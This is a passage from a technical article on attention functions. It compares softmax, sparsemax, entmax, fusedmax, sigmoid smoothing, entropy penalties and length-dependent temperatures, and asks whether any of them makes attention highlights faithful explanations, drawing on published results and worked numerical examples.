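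With a = 2 this is sparsemax, and as a approaches 1 it turns into softmax. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) uses a = 1.5 in every layer of an image model. The table shows what all three functions give for the same scores.

| Score | Softmax | Entmax, a = 1.5 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
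| Effective number of tokens | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Sparsemax gives low-scoring tokens zero weight, but it also favors the top token more strongly over the second. The top token has 62% of the pair's combined weight under softmax and 75% under sparsemax. If the problem with a highlight is that one word overshadows a useful second word, applying sparsemax to the same scores makes it worse.

Sparsemax gives a token all the weight if its score is at least 1 higher than every other token's. When only two tokens have any weight and their scores differ by g, their weights are (1 + g)/2 and (1 − g)/2, so the smaller one reaches zero at g = 1. At that gap, softmax would still split the weight between the two tokens 73 to 27. Entmax with a = 1.5 gives a token all the weight if its lead is at least 2. In the sentence "rash began after new drugs", the score for "drugs" was exactly 2 higher than the score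 for "rash". Softmax gave "rash" 11% of the weight, but either sparse function would give it zero and highlight only "drugs".

Extra low-scoring tokens don't dilute sparsemax's weights either. In the earlier example, where one token scored 5 higher than the rest, softmax gave that token 94% of the weight among 10 tokens and 13% among 1,000. Sparsemax gives it 100% in both cases.

### "Age" stays on top

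Sparsemax and entmax can't move the highlight to a better word if the scores stay the same. Martins and Astudillo prove that sparsemax, like softmax, never gives a lower weight to a token with a higher score, and the entmax formula has the same property. If "age" has the highest score in "age 84 with chronic kidney disease", it keeps the largest weight.

In the invented figures for that note, softmax gave "age" 0.80 and "84" 0.07, which implies a score gap of about 2.4. Sparsemax would therefore put all the weight on "age". This would also change the model's output, because the contributions would total 0.1 instead of 0.59. Most of the 0.59 came from "kidney" and "84". The new highlight would correctly show the only state that the final layer used, but the model would lose most of its evidence.

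*Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) makes this kind of swap without retraining, using entmax in the last layer or layers of a model that relates images to text, on the reasoning that the tail of small weights is mostly noise. That may be true for a given model, but in the constructed note the tail carried the useful information.

Retraining with a sparse function can change the scores, and so the order of the words. It also changes how they compete. In the value-softmax model from earlier, a token's score rose at the rate γ αᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where uᵢ was its usefulness and ū the weighted average. Using Martins and Astudillo's formula for the derivative of sparsemax, the rate becomes

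deᵢ/dt = γ (uᵢ − m)

for tokens with a weight above zero, where m is the plain average usefulness of those tokens. For all other tokens the rate is zero, and their vectors stop improving as well.

In the earlier example, two tokens start with equal scores and usefulness values of 0.5 and −0.5. With softmax, the leading token reaches 90% of the weight at a training time of about 30. With sparsemax, it has all the weight by a time of about 2.4, when the model's probability for the right answer is only 76%. The other token's vector then keeps pointing towards the wrong label, whereas under softmax it eventually becomes useful too. The sparse highlight is accurate here, since the second token contributes nothing, but chance still determined which token got the weight. In a real classifier, other texts train the same parameters and can give weight back to a word that had lost it.

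### Keeping phrases together

Sparsemax and entmax ignore the order of the words, so they can keep "tablet" and "month" from "one tablet once a month" and drop the rest. Fusedmax favours runs of adjacent words. It first replaces the scores eᵢ with smoothed scores yᵢ, which minimise

Σ (yᵢ − eᵢ)² + Σ |yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ|

and then applies sparsemax. The second sum penalises differences between neighbours. If the scores 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 and 0 belong to four consecutive words, smoothing turns them into 1.5, 1.5, 0.35 and 0.35, and the weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.

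If the two middle words swap places, the weights in the new order are 0.77, 0.12, 0.12 and 0. The word with a score of 0.2 now gets as much weight as the word with 1.5, because it is between two high-scoring words. Fusedmax could therefore highlight "84" together with "age" if their scores were close enough, but with the gap of 2.4 in the constructed note, "age" would still get all the weight.

Patel and colleagues also used fusedmax to extract medication instructions from medical conversations. They had about 45,000 training passages with labels such as "twice a week". For the experiments below, they added 150 passages in which annotators had marked the relevant phrase, and they tested on 500 other marked passages. Word F1 measures how well the extracted words match the marked ones. Longest-run F1 counts only the longest unbroken stretch they share.

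| Source of the scores | Function for the weights | Word F1 | Longest-run F1 | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | Softmax | 46.7 | 44.8 | 52.8 |
| Simple formula | Fusedmax | 42.4 | 43.5 | 51.6 |
| Simple formula | Softmax, then fusedmax | 49.3 | 51.3 | 49.9 |
| Small transformer | Softmax | 51.7 | 48.1 | 47.7 |
| Small transformer | Fusedmax | 47.3 | 49.6 | 49.7 |
| Small transformer | Softmax, then fusedmax | 51.7 | 55.4 | 53.3 |

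Fusedmax almost always extracted unbroken phrases, but it more often chose the wrong part of the conversation. Training with softmax and switching to fusedmax for the last few passes through the data gave the best results. With the small transformer, this left word F1 unchanged and raised longest-run F1 by 7 points.

The late switch may help because fusedmax can exclude the right phrase early in training and then get little signal to bring it back. One result without marked phrases fits this. When the simple formula supplied the scores and the task was to find changes such as "stop" or "increase", word F1 was 22.8 with softmax and 5.1 with fusedmax. The F1 for predicting the label was 51.7 with softmax and 9.2 with fusedmax.

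Fusedmax is also more practical for displays, because every word with a weight above zero belongs to the extracted phrase. With softmax, Patel and colleagues had to tune a cut-off on marked examples. But their scores measure agreement with phrases people chose, and they didn't test whether removing an extracted phrase would change the predicted label.

### Words and encoder states

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) repeated Jain and Wallace's correlation tests with sparsemax. They trained recurrent classifiers and small two-layer transformers on film reviews, single sentences from reviews, and newsgroup posts. For each text, they compared the attention weights with the importance of the words and, separately, of the encoder states. The table shows the average Kendall's τ between attention weights and gradient-based importance.

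| Model and texts | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | States, softmax | States, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, full film reviews | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, newsgroup posts | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, film-review sentences | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, full film reviews | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, newsgroup posts | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
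| Transformer, film-review sentences | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Sparsemax usually made attention a better guide to the states but had no consistent effect for words. With the leave-one-out results included, agreement between attention and word importance fell in seven of twelve comparisons and rose in five. It rose most for recurrent models on single sentences and fell most for transformers on full reviews.

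The near-perfect agreement for the states in recurrent models is less impressive than it looks, because a state with zero weight has no effect on the average and both measures of importance automatically give it zero. In a long review where sparsemax excludes most states, both rankings therefore put the same large group at the bottom. The columns for words matter more to someone reading highlighted text.

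To find out why the two sets of results differ, Meister and colleagues measured how many words influence each state by computing the entropy of this influence and dividing it by its maximum. For recurrent models on full film reviews, this ratio was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In a review of average length, 179 words, a ratio of 0.71 corresponds to about 40 equally influential words. Knowing that the model used the state at "waste" therefore narrows down the evidence much less than the highlight suggests.

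They also suspect that sparse attention leads the encoder to mix more context into each state. Their measurements give this little support, because the spread of influence was slightly lower with sparsemax in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

Another experiment used an adjustable version of sparsemax to vary how sparse attention was. On full film reviews, the agreement between attention and word importance tended to fall as attention became sparser. The team also tested whether sparser attention came with fewer important words, but the result is unclear because they write that importance became more spread out, while the correlations in their table have the opposite sign. Importance stayed widely spread in every setting, so even very sparse attention didn't identify a small set of decisive words.

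Meister and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume without further evidence that sparse attention is more interpretable. They acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out are imperfect standards. They also acknowledge that Treviso and Martins found sparse attention helpful for conveying a classifier's prediction to a reader, which tests communication rather than faithfulness.

### A task with a known answer

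In correlation tests, we don't know for certain what the model should attend to. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, built a task where this is known. Each input was a mosaic of nine small photos. One showed a car, a plane or a bird and determined the label. The other eight showed other things, such as ships and other animals. The training data gave the label but not the position of the relevant photo.

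One network scored the photos and another classified their weighted average. The researchers measured correct focus, which is how often the relevant photo got the highest score. Guessing would give 11%. They averaged either the raw photos or encoded versions of them, and they tried several ways to make attention sparser:

- an extra penalty on the entropy of the weights;
- sparsemax;
- spherical softmax, which squares the scores and divides by their total;
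- hard attention, which passes on only one photo.

| Attention | Raw photos: accuracy | Raw photos: correct focus | Raw photos: number with weight above 1% | Encoded photos: accuracy | Encoded photos: correct focus | Encoded photos: number with weight above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 4.2 | 95.1% | 86.2% | 4.7 |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 3.5 | 95.4% | 83.6% | 3.6 |
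| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 1.9 | 94.2% | 85.5% | 2.5 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 2.6 | 95.1% | 91.3% | 4.8 |
| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 1.3 | 74.5% | 86.5% | 1.5 |

Sparsemax improved correct focus by almost 12 percentage points on raw photos without reducing accuracy, but it made no real difference on encoded photos. It also didn't help on a simpler artificial dataset, where correct focus was 77.1% with sparsemax and 77.8% with softmax for raw inputs, and about 87% with both for encoded inputs.

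The number of photos with noticeable weight doesn't reliably indicate correct focus. For encoded photos, spherical softmax spread its weight over as many photos as ordinary softmax but had the best focus. The entropy penalty made attention sparser but didn't improve focus. So changing the function can help for reasons other than sparsity, perhaps because it changes how the scores develop during training.

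Pandey and colleagues also constructed cases in which a model classifies perfectly but focuses on the relevant part only about 70% of the time. In one case, the scoring network ranks two of the three relevant classes above the background and the third below it. When an input belongs to the third class, most of the weight goes to background items, and the classifier learns to predict that class when the weighted average resembles background. Sparsity wouldn't fix this error, because a model could put 100% of its weight on one background item and still give the right answer.

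In another case, a simple scoring network can't separate the relevant items from the background at all, but the classifier compensates. In the remaining case, a flexible classifier learns to predict the label from a nearly even average of the items before the scoring network has learned which items are relevant. Sparse attention should make this shortcut harder, because an average of one or two items contains less of the mixture that the classifier relies on.

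The mosaic task favours attention in one respect, because even the encoded version processes each photo separately, so a photo's vector contains nothing from its neighbours. A text encoder mixes information between tokens, as Meister and colleagues measured.

### Sparse selection at random

If a model passes only a few tokens on for further processing, the rest can't influence that later stage, which might make the model explainable by design. Arthanari, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers*, using yes-or-no questions about medical research. A small network scored the tokens, and only the top 128 went to the larger part of the model, while a lighter part still read the whole text. For comparison, the researchers trained a version that picked the 128 tokens at random.

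They then masked the 20% of tokens that each method ranked highest and, separately, the 20% it ranked lowest, and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. With learned selection, the average drop was 0.328 for the highest-ranked tokens and 0.006 for the lowest-ranked. With random selection, the drops were 0.043 and 0.031, which isn't a significant difference. Ordinary softmax attention from the last layer of BERT also passed the test, with a drop of 0.294 for its highest-ranked tokens. BERT was more accurate than the model with learned selection (87.6% versus 82.7%).

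The learned scores therefore made the ranking informative, and exact zeros weren't necessary. The random version was very unlikely to pass because it drew a new selection each time it processed a text, so masking one selection didn't affect the next. Its failure still shows that a narrow bottleneck alone isn't enough. The test provides little evidence about the top one or two words, since 20% of an average text in these data is about 73 tokens.

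### Long inputs

The best evidence for entmax concerns accuracy on long inputs. Softmax weights spread out as a text grows, but with entmax, adding a token whose score is below the threshold leaves the other weights unchanged. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Treviso and Martins, 2025) proves this and shows that entmax weights can stay concentrated at any length if the number of tokens above the threshold grows much more slowly than the text.

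Plain entmax can also become too sparse. The range between the highest and lowest scores tends to widen in longer texts, so more of the relevant tokens may fall below the threshold. Adaptive-scalable entmax multiplies the scores by

δ + β(ln n)^γ

before applying entmax, where n is the length of the text. This works like a temperature that depends on length. Each head computes β and γ separately for each position, so it can sharpen its attention as the text grows (γ above zero) or soften it (γ below zero).

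Vasylenko and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on much longer ones. One task was to look up the values for several keys.

| Attention | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Entmax | 92.7% | 66.8% | 9.3% |
| Adaptive-scalable entmax | 99.2% | 96.4% | 76.7% |

The adaptive version was far better at the longest length, but plain entmax did worse than softmax at the two shorter lengths in the table. Exact zeros alone didn't produce the gain. The way the model represents word positions was at least as important. All the models in the table represented positions with a method developed for this work. With the widely used RoPE method, no version got more than 5% right at 256 tokens.

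These experiments measure whether the model gives the right answer, not whether its weights explain the answer. The lookup task would suit a test of explanations, because the relevant tokens are known and a researcher could check whether the non-zero weights fall on them. Even then, a zero weight in one layer wouldn't prove that a token had no influence, since its information can reach the output through other heads or layers. Entmax weights still sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add may still need an attention sink. If that sink is a full stop, sparsemax could give it all the weight, and the explanation would highlight only the full stop.

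### Training transformers to have readable circuits

Recent research uses sparsity to help specialists trace a transformer's computation, rather than to produce highlights for ordinary readers. The goal is to find a circuit, a small set of components that carries out a particular task.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing language models to use as few links between tokens as possible. For every pair of positions, the model computes the probability that a gate is open, then multiplies the softmax weight by 1 if the gate is open and by 0 if closed. All the gates at a position can be closed, so a head can add nothing there without sending its weight to a sink.

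Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the error in predicting the next token below a fixed limit. The pressure to close gates increases while the error is below the limit and eases when it is above. The sparse version of GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In the GPT-2 experiments, which used texts of 64 tokens, no more than about one position in seven in an average head read from any token at all.

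The circuits became smaller too. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, nine heads accounted for 90% of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across the tasks tested on both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the measured influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

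The fine-tuned model has fewer links for a researcher to check, but the original model could make similar predictions in a different way, so the simpler circuit may be a result of the fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, says this method's main limitation is that it requires fine-tuning a trained language model. Draye and colleagues also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

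A circuit can be readable without peaked attention. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the model's parameters sparse and kept softmax attention. In their sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. On simple Python code tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

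One of these circuits decides how many brackets are needed to close a list. A head attends almost equally to every token and averages a signal that is present only at opening brackets. The average is higher inside nested lists, and a later head turns it into a yes-or-no decision. Highlighting tokens by the averaging head's attention would produce an almost uniform highlight that looks useless. But the researchers understood the circuit well enough to predict a new error, in which a long list dilutes the average and the model closes too few brackets. They confirmed the error in the full model and in similarly capable ordinary models.

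The main drawback of weight-sparse models is inefficiency. Gao and colleagues describe them as extremely inefficient to train and use, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead limit the number of active neurons and leave attention as it is. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the non-zero parameters in weight-sparse models have an understandable role on their own, unlike those in ordinary models.

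A readable circuit can still be unfaithful. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, largely reproduced the finding of smaller circuits and then compared these circuits with the full models. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", one head attended strongly to the person's name in the full model but equally to every token in the extracted circuit. The circuit still worked because it kept only signals that were strong at names and weak elsewhere, so it reached the right answer differently from the full model.

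In a related task, Drori extracted circuits using only sentences that mentioned two people of different genders. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time. These problems come from the extraction method, which favors small circuits that perform well on a narrow task, and don't show that training sparse models is a mistake. Draye and colleagues use a different method, but they also report whichever way of switching off components outside the circuit gives the smallest circuit, so their circuits need the same kind of check.

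## Does controlling the temperature or smoothing the weights help?

Controlling the temperature or smoothing the weights can help, but attention may need to be sharper or flatter depending on the model. Changing the temperature after training can't move a highlight to a better word. The known improvements are in accuracy or in agreement with words that people marked, and none of them is evidence that a highlight became more faithful.

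### Too flat and too narrow in speech recognition

*Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition* (Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2015) describes two problems with softmax attention. Its recurrent model turns a recording into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. For each phoneme, the model computes attention weights over frames, which are short slices of the recording. A recording can have thousands of frames, and softmax gives all of them some weight, so many irrelevant frames add noise to the average. Softmax also tends to put most of the weight on one frame, which stops the model from combining several relevant ones.

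Their remedy for the noise was sharpening. They lowered the temperature, kept only the k frames with the highest scores, or limited attention to a window around the previous position. Their remedy for the narrow focus was smoothing, which replaces the exponential in softmax with the sigmoid function σ(e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−e)):

αᵢ = σ(eᵢ) / Σⱼ σ(eⱼ)

A sigmoid never exceeds 1, so one very high score can't overwhelm several fairly high ones.

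They trained one model with softmax and another with smoothing, and then sharpened the attention weights of the finished models. The table shows the phoneme error rates on ordinary recordings.

| Trained with | Weights unchanged | Temperature 0.5 | Top 10 frames only | Top frame only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.0% | 18.7% | 17.9% | 22.3% |
| Smoothing | 17.6% | 18.4% | 18.7% | 24.7% |

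Training with smoothing lowered the error slightly, though chance may explain part of the difference because the test recordings came from only 24 speakers. Sharpening a model after training mostly made it worse, and keeping only the top frame raised the error by 4.3 points for the softmax model and 7.1 points for the smoothed model. Highlighting only the top frame would therefore have left out evidence that both models used.

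Sharpening did help with long recordings, which the researchers made by joining shorter ones. Without it, the softmax model lost track of the audio in recordings longer than about 200 phonemes. With a wide window, both models had an error rate of about 20% on recordings made from up to 11 shorter ones.

Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attention-Based End-to-End Speech Recognition on Voice Search*, found a larger benefit from smoothing in a model trained on 3,000 hours of Mandarin voice searches. The character error rate fell from 4.05% to 3.58%. The share of searches with any error fell from 9.10% to 7.43%, a difference of about 50 recordings out of 3,000. But they used σ(eᵢ) as the weight without dividing by the total, so the weights no longer had to sum to 1. That change may have helped as much as the flatter attention did.

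### Recolouring a finished highlight

The scores 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 and 0 from the section on sparse attention give these softmax weights at three temperatures.

| Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Effective number of tokens | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The words rank the same in every column, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number can't change their order. A display of the top k words therefore looks identical at every temperature. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 moves weight from the top word, and a little from the second, to the two lowest words.

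A developer can recolour a highlight using only the attention weights, without the scores. If the weights come from softmax at T = 1, raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the weights at temperature T. In a made-up example, the note "age 84 with chronic kidney disease", a temperature of 2 would lower the weight on "age" from 0.80 to 0.48 and raise the weight on "84" from 0.07 to 0.14. On a display scaled to the largest weight, "84" would go from 9% to 30% of full colour, so a doctor could see it. But "age" would still be the darkest word, "with" would also get some colour, and the display would no longer show the weights the model used.

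Applying the new temperature inside the model would make the highlight match the computation again but would also change the prediction. With the polarity scores invented for that note, the output would rise from 0.59 to 1.19.

### Training at another temperature

Training at a different temperature can change the scores, and so the order of the words. In the classifier with a single attention layer, it adds no new solutions, because doubling the vector v in the score formula exactly cancels a temperature of 2. But it does change how quickly the score gaps grow. At T = 2, training moves each score half as fast for the same weights, and softmax then halves that movement again.

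In the value-softmax example with two tokens, the leader reached 90% of the weight at a training time of about 30. Solving the same equations at a temperature of T = 2 gives the leader 68% at that time, while the probability of the right answer is 94% instead of 96%. The leader doesn't reach 90% until a time of about 2,300. A higher temperature can therefore make attention much less peaked with little loss of accuracy, but the token with the head start still gets the larger weight.

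In a text classifier, the order can also change. This happened for one set of film reviews when Sun and Lu raised the temperature from 10 to 100. Accuracy barely fell, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily have missed the change.

### Several high scores at once

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, whereas sigmoid outputs depend on the scores' actual values. In "rash began after new drugs", where "rash" scored 2 and "drugs" scored 4, softmax gave them weights of 0.11 and 0.82. Their sigmoid outputs are 0.88 and 0.98, so both words look important. If every score were 3 lower, the softmax weights would stay the same, but the sigmoid outputs would fall to 0.27 and 0.73. A display using sigmoid outputs can therefore highlight every word above a fixed cut-off such as 0.5, whether that is several words or none.

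*Neural Attention Models for Sequence Classification* (Shen and Lee, 2016) compared softmax with sigmoid smoothing on two text tasks. The first was choosing tags for programming questions, scored by mean average precision (MAP), which measures how near the top of a ranking the correct items are. The second was identifying the purpose of an utterance in a telephone conversation, such as making an offer.

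| Task | No attention | Softmax | Sigmoid smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags for questions (MAP) | 43.1% | 39.3% | 50.5% |
| Purpose of an utterance (accuracy) | 69.7% | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| The same, with three earlier utterances as context | 71.7% | 69.8% | 72.6% |

Smoothing did best in all three comparisons. Shen and Lee attribute this to softmax concentrating on the most relevant part of the text and making little use of the rest. However, their scores are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so softmax can't make one word's weight more than 7.4 times another's. In a question of average length, about 120 words, no word can get more than 6% of the weight, so the softmax model can't have concentrated on a single word. Smoothing limits the ratio further, to 2.7, so it may do better because it is close to a plain average of all the words.

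### Squaring the scores

Sigmoid attention can also be too flat. *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers* describes models trained only to classify whole sentences, whose sigmoid scores then have to pick out the relevant words. Two additional training terms push the lowest score in each sentence towards 0 and the highest towards the sentence's label (1 or 0). With a transformer underneath, the scores were often high for nearly every word. The researchers therefore squared them before computing the weights:

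αᵢ = σ(eᵢ)² / Σⱼ σ(eⱼ)²

Squaring reduces low scores much more than high ones. Suppose two words in a 30-word sentence have sigmoid scores of 0.99 and the other 28 have scores of 0.1. The two words together get 41% of the weight without squaring and 88% with it, split equally between them in both cases.

The table shows the MAP for ranking words against human markings, with each trained model's result averaged over five training runs.

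| Words to find | Random scores | Sigmoid | Squared sigmoid | Best single attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in exam essays | 34.0% | 48.9% | 53.9% | 48.0% |
| Errors in other learners' essays | 27.0% | 35.8% | 41.1% | 40.6% |
| Words that express uncertainty | 14.2% | 20.0% | 91.2% | 79.8% |

Squaring improved the ranking on all three datasets without reducing accuracy on whole sentences. Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, and the ranking used the scores before squaring, so the gain came from squaring's effect on training. In one sentence, the model with ordinary sigmoid attention gave every word a score of 0.99. The squared version gave 0.99 to "may" and "seems", the two words that express uncertainty, and about 0.2 or less to all the others except "not", which wrongly got 0.94.

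Whether attention needs sharpening also depends on the encoder. An earlier recurrent model with unsquared sigmoid attention scored 87.8% on the uncertainty task, while the transformer with the same kind of attention scored 20.0%.

Sigmoid scores were also useful when a sentence contained no expression of uncertainty. In one such sentence, they were close to zero for every word, with or without squaring, while the best attention head gave 0.67 to "shown", probably because its weights had to sum to 1. All of these tests measure agreement with human markings, so they are evidence only of plausibility.

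### When squaring isn't enough

*Finding the Needle in a Haystack* (Bujel, Caines and colleagues, 2023) applied the squared version to longer documents, including film reviews averaging 686 words. It used Longformer, a transformer designed for long texts. Most of the scores were close to 1, and squaring can't separate words whose scores are all about 0.99.

They suspect that too few tokens received a training signal. The additional training terms act only on the highest and lowest scores in a document, and on average only about 5% of the tokens received a signal. They therefore added a term that acts on every token, pushing the top k% of the scores towards the document's label and the rest towards 0, with k based on how much of the text people had marked as evidence. Another version also replaced Longformer with an ordinary transformer that processes one sentence at a time, so that context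 can't mix across sentences before the final attention layer.

| Method | MAP, evidence for positive reviews | MAP, evidence for negative reviews | F1 for whole reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.5% | 9.9% | – |
| Squared sigmoid | 7.8% | 10.6% | 93.4% and 93.5% |
| With a target for every token | 12.0% | 16.4% | 92.6% and 93.9% |
| With a target for every token, one sentence at a time | 26.8% | 29.8% | 91.9% and 90.8% |

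The squared sigmoid ranked words about as well as chance, although the model classified the reviews very well. The sentence-by-sentence version improved the rankings most but classified whole reviews slightly less accurately. The trade-off was worse on learners' essays. On one set, MAP rose only from 16.2% to 19.7%, while F1 for whole documents fell from 89.3% to 81.3%.

The target for every token also partly fixes the length of the highlight in advance. People had marked about 8% of the words in the film reviews, or 55 words in a review of average length. The target would still push about 55 words towards a high score in a review whose label depends on two words.

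### Penalising spread-out attention

Training can also narrow attention directly by adding its entropy to the loss. Liu, Greene and Dong (2022), in *A Novel Perspective to Look At Attention*, did this in a news classifier with two levels of attention. Each head at the lower level weights the words of an article, and the upper level weights the heads. The hope is that each head will represent a topic that a person can recognise from its most heavily weighted words. The loss is

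L = classification loss + λ × average entropy of the heads

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating the entropy H of one head shows that the penalty changes a token's score at a rate proportional to

αᵢ (ln αᵢ + H)

An entropy penalty raises a token's score only if the token's weight is greater than 1 divided by the effective number of tokens. In "rash began after new drugs", the effective number is 1.94, so the threshold is 0.52. The penalty would raise the score of "drugs" and lower the score of every other word, including "rash". It strengthens the words that already have the most weight, whether or not they are useful. This fits the mosaic experiment by Pandey and colleagues, in which an entropy penalty made attention sparser without improving its focus.

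Liu and colleagues used 180 heads for articles averaging 520 words and 30 heads for short items averaging 30 words. The effective numbers in the table come from their average entropies.

| λ | Long articles: effective number of words per head | Long articles: accuracy | Short items: effective number of words per head | Short items: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.8 | 80.5% | 8.8 | 70.0% |
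| 0.0001 | 9.5 | 79.0% | 7.0 | 69.4% |
| 0.001 | 1.04 | 72.9% | 1.08 | 58.2% |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 65.7% | 1.01 | 49.4% |

A mild penalty more than halved the effective number for long articles and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. A penalty ten times as strong left each head attending to about one word, and accuracy fell by 8 points on long articles and 12 on short items. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to keeping the number of heads fixed, since heads that each attend to one word leave out much of an article.

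At λ = 0.001, removing all the entropy from the long-article model lowers the loss by only about 0.003, and an 8-point fall in accuracy would normally raise it by far more. Training may therefore also have become stuck in a poor solution. Once a head has nearly all its weight on one word, the classification loss does little to increase the weights of other words, even if they would be more useful.

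Liu and colleagues report topic coherence only for the model without the penalty, so it's unknown whether the penalty made the topics more coherent. Coherence here is an automatic measure of how closely a topic's 25 top words are related. It averaged 0.58 for long articles and 0.56 for short items. The measure is a rough guide, since a list that included "horseshoes", "hardwood" and "mailbox" scored 0.61, while an easily recognisable list about schedules and events scored 0.38.

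Narrow attention within each article doesn't guarantee a narrow topic either, because a head can attend to a different word in each one. At λ = 0.001, the heads' attention across all the long articles was still spread over the equivalent of about 380 words.

### A temperature that depends on length

A fixed temperature can suit short texts and still leave attention too flat in long ones. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, therefore makes the temperature depend on the number of tokens n:

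αᵢ = exp(s ln n × eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s ln n × eⱼ)

Here s is a number each head learns. The formula is softmax with a temperature of 1 / (s ln n), so attention sharpens as the text grows. If the top token's score exceeds the next highest by more than 1/s, that token's weight approaches 1 in very long texts. If all the scores lie within a range narrower than 1/s, every weight approaches 0.

The table shows the leader's weight when all the other tokens have equal scores and s = 0.43, a value from one of Nakanishi's illustrations.

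| Tokens | Gap of 5, softmax | Gap of 5, scalable softmax | Gap of 2, softmax | Gap of 2, scalable softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.995 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.9996 | 0.007 | 0.28 |

Nakanishi chose the logarithm after training a language model that learned a separate multiplier for each text length n up to 1,024. The learned multipliers closely followed a constant plus a multiple of ln n.

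He then trained models with 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens and tested whether they could retrieve a seven-digit number hidden in longer texts. The softmax model retrieved the number only in short texts. The model with scalable softmax still found it fairly reliably in texts about ten times as long as its training texts. Replacing softmax only after training helped much less and made the model worse at predicting short texts. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that scalable softmax helped models handle longer texts with almost all the methods it tested for representing word positions.

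Powers of ln n other than 1 sometimes work better. Hayase and Karakida varied the power in Qwen-7B-Chat and measured how well the model predicted texts longer than its training window. Powers between 2 and 2.5 worked best, whereas Qwen's default is 1. They also repeated Nakanishi's experiment with a different small model and found that powers of 0.4 to 0.5 best fitted the learned multipliers. Their formula, unlike his, had no added constant, which may account for part of the difference. Under their theory, the right power can differ between models.

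Another method, Selective Attention, computes the temperature from the query instead of the length, according to *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a length-dependent temperature makes attention a better explanation. The closest evidence comes from Nakanishi, who measured how much attention each head gave to the hidden number in texts of 8,000 tokens. The best head gave it almost none in the softmax model but a large share with scalable softmax, and models were more likely to answer correctly when that share was high. But picking the best of 144 heads requires knowing where the number is, and a developer who wants to explain a prediction doesn't know the relevant words in advance. Nakanishi also didn't test whether removing the most heavily weighted tokens changed the answer.

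Scalable softmax also gives more weight to the leading token when that token is a generic word. In the constructed hospital note, "age" scored about 2.4 higher than "84", so softmax gave it about 11 times the weight of "84". If the two words had the same scores in a 1,000-token note, scalable softmax with s = 0.43 would give "age" more than 1,000 times the weight of "84".
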